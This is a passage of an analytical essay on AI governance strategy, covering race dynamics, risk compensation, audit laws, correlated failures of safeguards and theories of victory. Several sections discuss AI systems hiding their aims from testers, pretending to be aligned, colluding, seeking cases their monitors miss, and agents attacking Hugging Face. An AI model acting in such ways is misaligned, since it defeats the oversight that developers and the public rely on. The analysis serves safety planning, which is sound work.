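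Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma. Each would prefer that neither raced, and races only because it expects the other to. Verification can resolve this dilemma by showing each side that the other is holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would do better by racing whatever the other did, so an agreement would need a penalty for cheating as well as verification.

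It is uncertain whether Washington and Beijing would prefer mutual restraint or victory in a race to superintelligence. A leader who thinks superintelligence would probably escape control will prefer restraint, while one who thinks engineers can control it may prefer victory. Research that demonstrates the danger could therefore make an agreement more likely, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make it much harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research.

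Supporters of export controls can answer that a country with a lead has something to bargain with. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the country that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side keeps the bargain out of self-interest. But when the rewards of being first are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two countries is within a certain range. Export controls could move the gap into or out of that range.

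The bargain requires the leader to share technology, which export controls prevent. A government can still use its controls to reach an agreement if it is willing to relax them in return for a verified limit on training. The two policies are incompatible if the government wants to stay ahead permanently, because it has then ruled out the concession that the other side would want.

### Safety gains that developers spend on speed

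Technical safety research can weaken developers' restraint. A company that holds back because its models are dangerous has less reason to do so when they become safer.

Suppose a developer can release a cautious version of a system with a 2 per cent risk of disaster or a fast version with a 20 per cent risk. The fast version is more likely to beat competitors, and the developer will accept up to 10 extra percentage points of risk for that advantage. The difference is 18 points, so it releases the cautious version. Researchers then halve both risks, to 1 and 10 per cent. The difference is now 9 points, so the developer releases the fast version, and the risk of disaster rises from 2 to 10 per cent. To bring it back to 2 per cent, researchers would have to cut the fast version's risk to a tenth of its original level.

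Economists call this behaviour *risk compensation*. Robert Trager and four colleagues modelled it for companies that compete to build AI, and Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains their results. Cyclists who wear helmets may ride less carefully, but they usually keep some of the added safety. Companies have a further reason to take more risk, because their competitors can use the same safety improvement to go faster. In the model, this can cancel the improvement completely. It can even raise the total risk, as in the example above, but only under assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers very unlikely to hold in practice.

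The effect disappears when companies already operate near the limit of what their technology can do, because they have no more speed to gain. Any improvement in safety then makes the world safer. Small improvements are therefore least reliable when companies are moderately careful. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, reach a similar result for two rival states: if neither is using the riskiest technologies, risk compensation will weaken or reverse the benefit of making those technologies safer.

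Gan's calculations suggest a smaller loss. He raised the share of computing power that all three developers devoted to safety, then let them choose their speed again.

| Computing power spent on safety | Spent on capabilities in a race | Risk in a race | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

The race became faster each time, but the risk still fell. Gan also tried making safety research 25 per cent more productive. At an unchanged speed, this would have cut the risk from 75 to 63 per cent. The developers sped up, so it fell only to 66 per cent, and their extra speed cancelled about a quarter of the reduction. Across all the improvements he tested, the extra speed cancelled between 26 and 34 per cent of the reduction.

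A commenter on the forum post *Notes on risk compensation* objects that risk compensation requires meaningful restraint. If developers are already going as fast as they can, extra safety cannot make them go faster. The objection is sound but applies less now. OpenAI paused some of its training and slowed other work after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Holland & Knight. Better safeguards would presumably have let it resume earlier.

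Nobody has measured how much real developers speed up when their systems become safer. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides the closest evidence, from a laboratory game in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. This supports the models' assumption that competition changes how much risk people accept, but the players were not running AI companies, and the finding concerns their position in the race rather than a safety improvement.

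Safety research is still useful, since every improvement in Gan's race reduced the risk. But it should be combined with a limit on speed, so that developers cannot use the added safety to go faster.

### Weak rules and later binding ones

An early, weak rule can prevent a stronger one by making officials feel that they have dealt with the problem, which is one reason Kingdon gave for the closing of policy windows. The rule may also take away the authority that a stronger measure would need. In the United States, Congress can do this through *pre-emption*, by passing a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject.

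The White House accord risks only the first kind of harm. Its text, which Gan quotes, says that turning its commitments into law may make sense over time, and it takes no power away from anyone. The original FRONTIER Act risked the second, because it would have stopped states from imposing new audit duties even if the federal rules proved inadequate. An earlier draft proposed overriding state laws for three years. That is a short time for a legislature, but it could cover the years when audits matter most if a superhuman AI researcher arrives during 2027.

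California's law on frontier developers shows that an early rule can weaken later ones or make stricter ones easier to pass. In New York, Governor Hochul used a near copy of the California law to replace stricter terms that the legislature had already passed. In Illinois, legislators used it as a starting point and added outside audits.

People who favour starting with weak rules can point to the OECD's AI principles, which were non-binding when the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted them in 2019. Turobov (2026) notes in *Beyond the AI arms race* that by 2024 the G20 had endorsed them as a baseline and governments referred to them in their national strategies. This is progress, though governments can refer to the principles without requiring companies to follow them.

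The slowness of legislatures is another reason to begin with whatever can pass. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If he is right, waiting for an ideal law may mean having none when transformative AI arrives. But a slow legislature may also not correct its first attempt in time. It is therefore sensible to accept weak duties if necessary but to resist clauses that stop anyone from adding to them. For example, a federal law can set a minimum and let states demand more.

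### Supporters with different aims

Many people who support AI regulation worry about current harms, such as biased hiring software, surveillance and disinformation, while others mainly fear a catastrophe. The two groups have often treated each other as rivals for attention.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) suggest that people focused on near-term and long-term AI policy concerns use *incompletely theorised agreements*, an idea from constitutional law. In such an agreement, people support the same measure without settling why. This is useful when they have an urgent practical problem and cannot resolve their disagreement soon. In the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for example, governments with very different philosophies accepted a list of rights without first agreeing on where rights come from.

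Stix and Maas think that a divided group of experts has less influence because politicians start to treat it as a collection of interest groups. They contrast nanotechnology, where a public quarrel in 2003 reduced an uncertain field to a caricature of two camps, with the campaign against missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s, where natural and social scientists largely agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such defences. These cases are suggestive, but the missile campaign also benefited from a clear and limited demand.

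Stix and Maas propose joint work on military uses of AI, disinformation, and rules for publishing research that others could misuse. People worried about fraud and people worried about a future takeover may both want researchers to think carefully before releasing a powerful model.

An agreement between groups that support the same policy for different reasons can break down later if they have never discussed its limits. Suppose two groups support a national AI audit law, one expecting auditors to test for discrimination and the other expecting them to test whether AI systems help people make biological weapons. Once the law passes, the regulator has to decide what auditors will test first. If the only problem is a shortage of auditors, more money can solve it. But if companies offer to accept discrimination audits in return for a clause that forbids states to regulate catastrophic risks,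 each group will have to decide how much the other's concerns matter to it.

Stix and Maas name two other dangers of an early agreement. It may stop a conversation that would have led both groups to a better policy, or it may be too vague to change anything. Almost everyone can support a statement that developers should act responsibly, and a developer can claim to comply without changing its conduct. Stix and Maas advise agreeing on something specific, such as a certificate that requires particular safety tests.

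The Illinois law is specific enough, but it offers little to people who worry about present harms because it covers only very large disasters. They may still support it as a precedent for auditing AI companies. A legislator who wanted their lasting support would do better to offer something they value directly, such as protection for employees who report any serious harm.

### Whether shared priorities are enough

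Governments may agree more than talk of a race suggests. In July 2026, Aleksei Turobov of the Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge reported on an analysis of 1,041 policy documents, covering about ten years, from the United Nations, NATO, the African Union, the G20 and other international bodies. He and his colleagues found that very different organisations had arrived at similar priorities, including accountability for automated decisions, data protection, help for workers, and cooperation on security. They had reason to expect rivalry between the United States and China to split these bodies into camps.

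Turobov thinks this kind of agreement will last because it comes from problems that all the organisations face and does not depend on continued goodwill between governments. The organisations choose different methods, but he considers many of these *functionally equivalent*, meaning they achieve the same result. In his main example, Asia-Pacific economies want officials to approve the use of AI and keep the final say, South-East Asian governments want citizens to know when AI affects a decision about them, and the African Union wants explanations that make sense in local terms.

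This is good evidence that rivalry does not prevent all cooperation, and it weakens the case for insisting on one set of rules everywhere. It is much weaker evidence that measures are compatible, because people on both sides of most of the clashes above also share a priority. For example, security staff and auditors both want to make AI safer but need opposite things from the people who control a company's information.

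Turobov's example also shows that methods described as "equivalent" can differ greatly. An official may keep the final say without ever telling the citizen that AI was involved, and a citizen who receives a notice may have nobody to appeal to. In his essay, Turobov argues that all these methods let people examine and correct decisions, but he doesn't measure whether they do.

Functional equivalence is most useful where each government can act in its own way. Illinois could accept a European audit that covered the same questions, even if the auditors followed different rules. A limit on training gives governments less freedom to use their own methods. The US government will want to count chips in China by a method it trusts, and the Chinese government will want the same in America. Only negotiation can settle what each will let the other inspect, though the documents may show that both care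 about security.

### Resolving a clash

Separating two measures in time works if one of the conflicting needs is temporary. A developer could keep a training method secret while it gives a large advantage and let auditors discuss it publicly a year later. Congress could let a ban on new state laws expire on a fixed date. Both solutions have drawbacks if AI advances quickly. Gan points out that a delay in publication gives a company a head start, which restores part of the race. A temporary ban may outlast the period in which states could have acted usefully.

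If two measures conflict because one institution is asked to do both, giving them to different institutions works. Developers could each report to a public office that sets the same pace for all of them, instead of negotiating with each other. When companies do cooperate directly, Mondaq advises them to define the subject narrowly, share as little commercially sensitive information as possible and keep making their own decisions. Inside a company, one group of staff can guard the weights while another answers auditors' questions.

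Dividing the work between two institutions does not help if the other party sees them as one. The Commerce Department can administer export controls while the State Department negotiates with China, but Chinese officials will judge the American government by what both departments do.

In such cases, it is often better to make one measure conditional on the other. Congress could keep state audit laws in force until federal audits have begun and met a stated standard. A regulator could allow faster training only after independent tests showed that safety had improved, and could limit the speedup so that it offset only part of the improvement. The United States could promise to relax its export controls in stages as China accepted inspections, much as the leader in Stafford and Trager's model shares its discoveries in return for restraint.

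Each of these conditions needs someone who can tell whether it holds and whom both sides believe. An independent auditor could do this for the federal audits and the training rule. Inspectors would have to do it for the export controls, and they would need reliable ways to count and monitor chips, so the verification technology in the illustrative portfolio would be useful to the negotiators before they had agreed on any limit.

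## When safeguards add up and when they fail together

Two interventions are *complements* if they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values, and *substitutes* if they are worth less, because one does part of the other's job. For example, a smoke alarm and a fire brigade are complements, while two smoke alarms in the same room are substitutes.

Detecting danger and halting in response to it are complements. Suppose evaluators detect a dangerous AI system with probability d, and a detection leads the developer to halt with probability r. The protection is d × r. If d is 0.5 and r is 0.2, the protection is 0.10. Better tests that raise d to 0.9 increase the protection only to 0.18, because the developer still ignores four out of five warnings. A rule that raises r to 0.6 increases the protection to 0.30. Making both improvements increases it to 0.54, a gain of 0.44, compared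 with 0.28 for the two separate gains combined.

At the starting values, raising r by 0.04 does as much good as raising d by 0.10. People who call political will the bottleneck are in effect claiming that r is low and that raising it is the easier way to gain protection. That is plausible for dangers that companies already know about. But if a model hides its aims from its testers, d may be close to zero. In that case, even a developer that acted on every warning would have little protection.

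Extra detectors are substitutes for each other. If two teams each catch half of all dangerous systems, and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 75 per cent, and a third team raises that to 87.5. With r at 0.2, the second team adds 5 percentage points of protection and the third only 2.5. Having substitutes makes the loss of any one less serious. If one of the three teams closes, the other two still catch 75 per cent. If the developer stops heeding warnings, protection falls to zero however many teams there are.

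### Safety progress, risk evaluation and restraint

Joe Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025) adds a third factor, *safety progress*, to detection and halting. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, describes each developer as having a *capability frontier*, the most powerful systems it has built, and a *safety range*, the most powerful systems it could build safely. The aim is to keep the frontier within the range. Safety progress extends the range, for example through better ways to train or contain AI. Developers use *risk evaluation* to learn where the range ends and how close they are to it, and *capability restraint* to avoid going beyond it.

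He compares this to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime give off poison gas when touched. The explorers need a heat lamp to melt the slime safely, a flashlight to find it, and the patience to wait until the way is clear.

In the formula, risk evaluation determines d and restraint determines r. Safety progress determines what happens after a halt. Development can continue if researchers learn to make the next system safe, but otherwise the halt has to last indefinitely. Carlsmith calls that outcome *costly non-failure*, because humanity keeps control of AI but gives up some of the main benefits of superintelligence. Research and restraint are therefore complements, and slow research is worth most if a halt gives it time to finish. In a later essay, Carlsmith supports significant effort on restraint but disagrees with advocates who want the safety field to give up almost all technical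 work for it.

One country's restraint can also complement another's. In an example with invented figures, Carlsmith supposes that the risk of extinction is 50 per cent if one country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if a second country does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If the second country is racing and the first could beat it, the first adds 10 percentage points to the risk by holding back. If the second is holding back, the first cuts the risk by 40 points by doing the same. On such figures, American restraint would do slight harm without Chinese restraint and much good with it.

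Carlsmith does not think people should prepare for every conceivable version of the problem, since the worst versions might call for a highly coercive world government. But he is disturbed that many approaches seem to include no plan for what to do if alignment turns out to be very hard.

### Chains and alternatives

A plan is a *chain* if it works only when all its conditions hold, and it contains *alternatives* if any one of several conditions is enough. If three independent conditions each have a 50 per cent chance of holding, a chain succeeds 12.5 per cent of the time and a set of alternatives succeeds 87.5 per cent of the time.

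In *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, Michael Dickens (2026) calls these two kinds of plan depth-first and breadth-first. In his model of a breadth-first plan, one action works if condition A holds, a second needs only B, and a third needs only C, so the plan still works if any two of the conditions fail. He thinks breadth matters most in the first few branches of a plan, because they cover most of the probability. Writing such plans would also show which routes to safety depend on the fewest conditions and where there are gaps. He wants companies to publish what they will do if a step fails, and he considers Barnett and Scher's study of four scenarios the broadest published plan.

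His main example of a chain is Google DeepMind's 2025 approach, which he thinks is the best plan from any frontier developer. Dickens lists eight conditions and says there are many more:

1. AI improves at a fairly predictable pace, without unexpectedly large jumps.
2. Once stronger capabilities appear, there is enough time to work out safeguards.
3. Somebody can tell which level of capability is dangerous.
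4. Tests reveal dangerous capabilities if a model has them.
5. Google can align the AI that it uses for alignment research, or can spot misalignment easily, or does not need that AI to be aligned.
6. Google will spend enough computing power on alignment research and not divert it to something more profitable.
7. An AI useful enough to solve alignment is not itself a threat to humanity's survival.
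8. An AI short of superintelligence can solve alignment.

If each condition independently had a 90 per cent chance of holding, all eight would hold with probability 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. Each would need a chance of about 98.7 per cent for the whole chain to reach 90 per cent. But these conditions are not independent. For instance, developers are more likely to have time to respond if AI improves gradually. If the eight conditions always held or failed together, each with a 90 per cent chance, the chain would succeed 90 per cent of the time. Such correlation makes a chain more likely to succeed, although it makes a set of alternatives less reliable. Dickens acknowledges in a footnote that the joint probability of the conditions matters, not their number.

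### Dickens's reading of the Google DeepMind paper

The first condition is *approximate continuity*, the assumption that capabilities will not jump sharply when computing power and research effort grow gradually. Shah and colleagues say in the paper that they rely on it. In *On Google's Safety Plan*, Zvi Mowshowitz called this assumption "scary" and pointed to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as fairly discontinuous jumps. According to a reply on behalf of Shah and colleagues, they meant their approach to handle larger jumps than those, though they acknowledged that they could be wrong.

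The second condition is less accurate, because Shah and colleagues allow for a period in which progress leaves very little time to react. In *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* (Filan, 2025), the podcaster Daniel Filan asked Albanie, one of those colleagues, what would happen if DeepMind needed new safeguards every few days. Albanie answered that AI would have to do much of the safety work, and that development would have to stop if nobody could be confident enough that it was safe to continue. The approach therefore depends less on having enough time than on being willing to stop. But Shah and colleagues warn that one company's restraint may accomplish little if an incautious competitor races ahead.

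The third and fourth conditions fit the company's layers of protection against misuse. These layers include limiting access to the model, guarding its weights, training it to refuse harmful requests, and monitoring how people use it. But Shah and colleagues call for them only if tests show a dangerous capability, so if the tests miss it, the company may never put them in place.

The last four conditions all concern using AI to align more capable AI, and they are where Dickens goes furthest beyond the text. Shah and colleagues call automation a way to speed up alignment research, not their main aim. Albanie told Filan that automation becomes "fairly foundational" if progress is fast, and that the company otherwise has a more varied portfolio. Mowshowitz reads the plan much as Dickens does and regards using AI to align more capable AI as its core.

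Both readings can be right, for different speeds of progress. If the last four conditions matter only when progress is fast, then only the first four matter when it is slow, and they all hold with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. At even odds between fast and slow progress, the chance of success is about 0.54. This estimate is somewhat high, because the approach uses AI to help people judge other AI at any speed, so part of the fifth condition always applies. And if Lifland and his colleagues are right about 2027, fast progress is more likely than slow.

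Dickens also says that the whole plan fails if any one condition fails. This is too strong for misalignment, where either of the paper's two lines of defence could work if the other fails. If training gives a model the wrong aims, monitoring and access controls may still prevent severe harm. Dickens accepts that the two lines give the plan some breadth but wants more breadth within each part. The protection they provide together depends on whether they fail in the same cases.

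### Layered defence and shared failure

*Layered defence*, or defence in depth, means using several safeguards so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. If three safeguards each fail 30 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all three fail together 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3³ = 0.027).

A *shared failure* is one cause that defeats several safeguards at once. Suppose a shared failure has a 10 per cent chance of defeating all three safeguards, and each still fails 30 per cent of the time overall. When the shared cause is absent, each must then fail with probability (0.3 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 0.22. All three fail with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.22³, which is about 11 per cent, four times the earlier figure. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would reduce this only to 10.2 per cent, and adding more could not bring it below 10 per cent. Halving the chance of the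 shared cause would reduce the probability that all three fail to 6.7 per cent, even if each safeguard still failed 30 per cent of the time.

A single mistaken assumption can make several safeguards fail together. In September 2008 an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, released several tonnes of helium into its tunnel. According to *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026), the flow was well above the worst that an earlier risk analysis had considered credible. Any safeguards designed for the smaller flow would have been inadequate for the same reason. Shah and colleagues' assumption of continuity creates a similar risk, because a sudden jump in capability could defeat both the training methods and the monitoring.

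Safeguards can also fail together without any single event, simply because some cases are hard for all of them. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses a formula from research on software reliability to describe this. If b and t are the probabilities that two safeguards fail on a given case, the chance that both fail, averaged over all cases, is

mean(b) × mean(t) + cov(b, t).

The covariance, cov(b, t), is positive if the safeguards tend to be weak on the same cases and negative if each is strong where the other is weak. Suppose half of all cases are easy and half are hard, and two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of the easy cases and 50 per cent of the hard ones. Each misses 30 per cent overall, so independence would imply that both miss 9 per cent. In fact, both miss 1 per cent of the easy cases and 25 per cent of the hard ones, or 13 per cent overall. If the second reviewer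 instead missed 50 per cent of the easy cases and 10 per cent of the hard ones, both would miss only 5 per cent, so two methods with different weaknesses can do better than two independent ones.

People who work separately often have the same weaknesses. Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who tested 27 programs that people had written independently from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

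These figures assume that cases arise by chance. An AI system trying to evade its overseers would look for the hard cases, and the two similar reviewers would both miss 25 per cent of them. Shared weaknesses are therefore more serious for misalignment than for ordinary accidents.

Two AI models may resemble each other more than two people do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate was substantially higher for more accurate models, and for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Capable models may agree partly because they settle on the wrong answer closest to the right one, rather than because they share flaws. But *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) used a different measure and also found that mistakes become more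 similar as capability rises. A developer that has one model check another's work should therefore expect less extra protection as models improve, unless it chooses a different kind of model as the checker.

The same problem could affect an audit law. An established software standard counts a reviewer as independent if it is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Ghanem points out that two separate organisations can meet that test while using the same AI model, and so have the same blind spots. He proposes measuring independence directly. Testers give a checker some flaws that the developer's model produced and some that came from elsewhere, then divide the checker's miss rate on the model's flaws by its miss rate on the others. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. If an auditor's AI missed 50 per cent of the model's flaws and 20 per cent of the others, the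 ratio would be 2.5. Nobody has yet measured this across writing, defending and testing software together, and Ghanem calls his claim that the three fail together a hypothesis.

Developers can make safeguards less likely to fail together by keeping them separate. At ATLAS, one of the collider's detectors, engineers built a safety system that can shut equipment down independently of the system that normally runs it. Shah and colleagues recommend separating the people who attack a safeguard from those who design it, so that the two groups do not have the same blind spots. They also warn against training a model on its monitor's verdicts, because the model might learn to hide bad behaviour from the monitor instead of giving it up. Training and monitoring would then fail on the same cases.

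### Which alignment techniques fail together

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) asked which alignment techniques are likely to fail under the same conditions. They chose seven techniques and seven conditions, then used published research and their own reasoning to judge whether each condition could make each technique fail.

Three of the techniques are easy to add to current training methods. In training on human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. In training on AI feedback, another AI rates the answers according to written principles. In weak-to-strong training, a less capable supervisor teaches a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outperform the supervisor.

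Debate and representation engineering would probably cost somewhat more or need more development. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and adjust the patterns inside a model that correspond to a concept such as honesty.

The most expensive techniques are iterated amplification and Scientist AI. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AI systems can handle, trains a stronger system on the result, and repeats the process. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own.

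| Condition | Techniques it could defeat, in Dung and Mai's table |
|---|---|
| Developers will not pay the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| AI pretends to be aligned from early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
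| Training on a narrow bad task makes AI misbehave widely | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

They rated three combinations as unclear: whether cost would defeat debate, and whether capability jumps or collusion would defeat Scientist AI.

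AI feedback and weak-to-strong training could fail under the same six conditions. Human feedback shares five of them and avoids the sixth, collusion, only because no AI takes part in the rating. A company that used all three techniques would still be exposed to those five conditions. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because only the last condition in the table could make both fail. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining them, though they know of no highly general system trained through debate.

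They also argue that researchers should often prefer a technique with different weaknesses to a more reliable one that shares the weaknesses of existing safeguards. Suppose an existing safeguard fails 30 per cent of the time. If a second safeguard fails 20 per cent of the time, but only when the first does, both fail together 20 per cent of the time. If the second instead fails 40 per cent of the time, independently of the first, both fail 12 per cent of the time.

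The table is most useful as a guide to what researchers should test. Dung and Mai ran no experiments, gave no probabilities, and call their analysis exploratory and highly uncertain. They count a condition as a weakness if it creates a non-negligible chance of failure, so two techniques with the same weakness might still fail on different occasions, and a technique with one likely weakness may be worse than one with four unlikely ones. They also left out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, so their results mainly concern Google DeepMind's first line of defence and do not show that the second would fail with it.

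Their table also disagrees with their text. The table does not list deception or collusion as weaknesses of iterated amplification, but according to the text, the AI systems working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. If the text is right, the technique has four weaknesses instead of two, and their claim that it is one of the two techniques with the fewest is wrong. For Scientist AI, the effect of capability jumps is unclear in the table but a weakness in the text. The overlap among the three cheap techniques does not depend on these entries, and plausibly arises because all three rely on the same basic training method and on someone's ability to judge the results.

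### Safeguards that depend on one institution

A company's technical safeguards may all depend on its management's continued consent. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's rule that when a model reaches a warning threshold, corporate bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve the response. Company co-founder Shane Legg leads that council (Google DeepMind, 2025). If management decided that safety had become too expensive, it could cut testing, monitoring and access restrictions in the same week.

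Outsiders have reason to consider this possibility, though the evidence is thin. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by the campaign group PauseAI, accuses the company of releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in violation of voluntary commitments that Google signed at a summit in Seoul. Nobody could enforce those commitments. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post suspects that a developer would ignore or amend its published safety plan if the plan conflicted with building more capable models.

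Suppose a company has four safeguards that each fail 20 per cent of the time, independently, as long as management supports them. All four fail together 0.16 per cent of the time. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that management abandons them all, the figure rises to about 5.2 per cent. A fifth internal safeguard of the same quality would reduce it only to 5.0 per cent. An outside regulator with the power to halt the company would reduce it to 2.6 per cent, even if the regulator failed half the time for unrelated reasons.

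Public safeguards can depend on a single government in the same way. The White House accord, the executive order on early access to new models and the dialogue with China all began in 2026 under one president. His term ends in January 2029, and his successor could drop all three. The laws in Illinois, California and New York depend less on the next presidential election, but Congress could override all of them with one act.

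One way to find such weaknesses is to list, for each safeguard, whose consent and money it needs and which assumptions it relies on, and then look for repeated entries. In the illustrative portfolio, the independence of auditors would appear twice, which is the weakness that the test of cover revealed. Separate institutions can also respond to the same pressure. If politicians and executives both feared that China was about to take the lead, Congress might override the state laws in the same year that companies weakened their own safeguards. Researchers with philanthropic funding could probably keep working that year, but they have no power to halt a developer.

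## Putting interventions in order

Which intervention should come first depends on what the strategy is meant to achieve. Negotiators who want a treaty need verification tools before it takes effect, while a government that plans to win the AI race outright may never use them. Planners therefore do best to describe the end state first, then work back to what has to start now.

### Theories of victory

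A *theory of victory*, a term borrowed from warfare, describes a lasting safe end state and a plausible way to reach it. In 2024 the research organisation Convergence Analysis urged people who work on AI governance to say which theory they hold. People in the field have often described their goal as a list of disasters to prevent, but a measure against one disaster may undermine the measures against another. Planning for one safe end state may be easier than guarding against each disaster separately.

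Convergence Analysis proposes five criteria. A good end state is *existentially secure*, which means AI would probably not cause an existential catastrophe for hundreds or thousands of years. It also keeps humanity's options open, since people might never be able to leave a safe but oppressive world. The route has to be plausible, which rules out persuading every AI company to stop voluntarily and at once. It has to consist of steps people can take, which rules out hoping for a technical barrier that nobody foresees. The theory should also hold up in different scenarios, so it will probably consist of several conditional plans, such as one in case transformative AI arrives early and another in case it arrives late.

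The demand for such low risk arises because annual risk accumulates. If the risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent every year, humanity has a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century. At 0.1 per cent a year the chance is 90 per cent, but over a thousand years it falls to 37 per cent again. These figures hold only if the risk never declines. If it starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every decade, the chance of a catastrophe ever happening is only about 18 per cent. A good plan can therefore include a period of moderate risk, if people use it to reduce the risk.

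Some ways of reaching an end state are available only for a limited time, as the early history of nuclear weapons shows. The United States was the only country with the bomb from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Albert Einstein wanted governments to use that time to form a world government. Bertrand Russell wanted America to force other countries to disarm while it still could, by war if necessary, and then wanted an international authority to take over all the bombs and uranium. Einstein replied that even a victorious war would leave Western Europe in ruins. The two men wanted much the same end state, but Russell's plan depended on the American monopoly.

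### Three end states for AI

In a *moratorium*, governments jointly forbid AI development beyond some threshold for as long as necessary. People would keep the benefits of weaker systems and could lift the ban once they had robust safeguards. But every country would fear that a rival was secretly gaining a decisive advantage, and Convergence Analysis thinks a moratorium would need more global coordination than the world has ever achieved. A moratorium would also become harder to enforce over time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of a ban, says the ceiling on computing power would have to fall as training methods became more efficient. After enough decades the ban might cover ordinary computers, so a ten-year ban is a much more modest proposal than a permanent one.

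An *AI leviathan* is a well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that enforces the limits on everybody else. One country might build it first and impose it, or several might build it together. This would solve the problem of enforcement, but a mistake in building it might be impossible to undo. Samuel Hammond, who has written a series of essays on the idea, would keep it under human control, but malicious people could then try to seize it.

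Convergence Analysis suggests that a leviathan is not worth building if the first transformative AI is more likely to have bad goals than a moratorium is to succeed without the leviathan. That comparison seems mistaken. Suppose the AI has a 30 per cent chance of bad goals and the moratorium has a 20 per cent chance of success. Under this rule, the leviathan is not worth building, although it has a 70 per cent chance of success. If the two failures are equally bad, the right comparison is between the chance of bad goals and the chance that the moratorium *fails*.

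*Defensive acceleration*, a term from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, means developing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones. Governments might pay for AI that finds security holes in software or detects new diseases, and forbid some offensive uses. *Preparing for launch*, from the American think tank Institute for Progress, similarly argues that the order in which AI capabilities appear may matter as much as which ones appear. This is hard because companies follow profit, and people can't always tell in advance whether a technology will help attackers or defenders. If governments also have to slow offensive work abroad, they face the same coordination problem as with a moratorium. Convergence Analysis thinks defensive acceleration may work better alongside another theory than alone.

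A commenter on the post suggested a fourth end state, in which a few powers have advanced AI and avoid conflict because they get along or fear retaliation. Another commenter replied that these powers would keep racing to build more capable systems, so the balance would last only a few years. That objection is hard to answer if the goal is existential security.

### The same intervention under different end states

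An intervention's value depends on the choice of end state. The table below applies the three end states to the illustrative portfolio and adds two other policies for comparison.

| Intervention | Moratorium | AI leviathan | Defensive acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification technology | Essential | Useful if several countries build the system together | Useful if countries agree to slow offensive work |
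| US–China limit on training | Essential | An obstacle to a country that wants to build the system first | Mixed, because it may slow defensive tools too |
| Foundational research | Needed before anyone lifts the ban | Needed before anyone gives the system power | One useful defence among several |
| Audit law and trained auditors | Useful for finding breaches | Useful for checking the builders | Useful for finding dangerous capabilities early |
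| Protecting model weights from theft | Useful | Essential | Useful |
| A larger American lead over China | Of little use, perhaps harmful | Valuable if America is to build the system | Valuable if America spends the lead on defence |

Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues made a broader comparison in *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They use *strategic vision* to mean a high-level view of how to get through the transition to powerful AI. They rated nine visions on feasibility and on three dangers: takeover by misaligned AI, war brought on by competition over AI, and a small group using AI to concentrate power. Better cybersecurity at AI developers was desirable in almost all the visions. A larger American lead over China was less valuable in visions meant to preserve an international balance of power.

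The ratings are subjective, but they help people find the source of a disagreement. Delaney and colleagues trace the choice between visions to uncertainty about facts, such as how fast AI will progress and how much it will change relations between states. Two officials who argue about export controls may really disagree about one of these questions.

People who do not know which end state is achievable can favour interventions that help with several, such as public awareness and stronger governance organisations, which are Convergence Analysis's examples. They can also bet on an intervention that suits one end state, and this can be the better choice even if that end state is less likely than not. To use invented figures, suppose that better security is worth 3 units whichever end state proves achievable, while an agreement to limit training is worth 8 if a moratorium is achievable and on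 average −0.5 otherwise. If p is the probability that a moratorium is achievable, the agreement is the better investment when 8p − 0.5(1 − p) is greater than 3, which is when p is above about 41 per cent.

### From an end state to a schedule

Once planners have chosen an end state, they can use the critical path method to find out what to start first. Morgan Walker of the chemical company DuPont and James Kelley of the computer maker Remington Rand developed it in the late 1950s. It has six stages:

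1. List the steps that lead to the end state.
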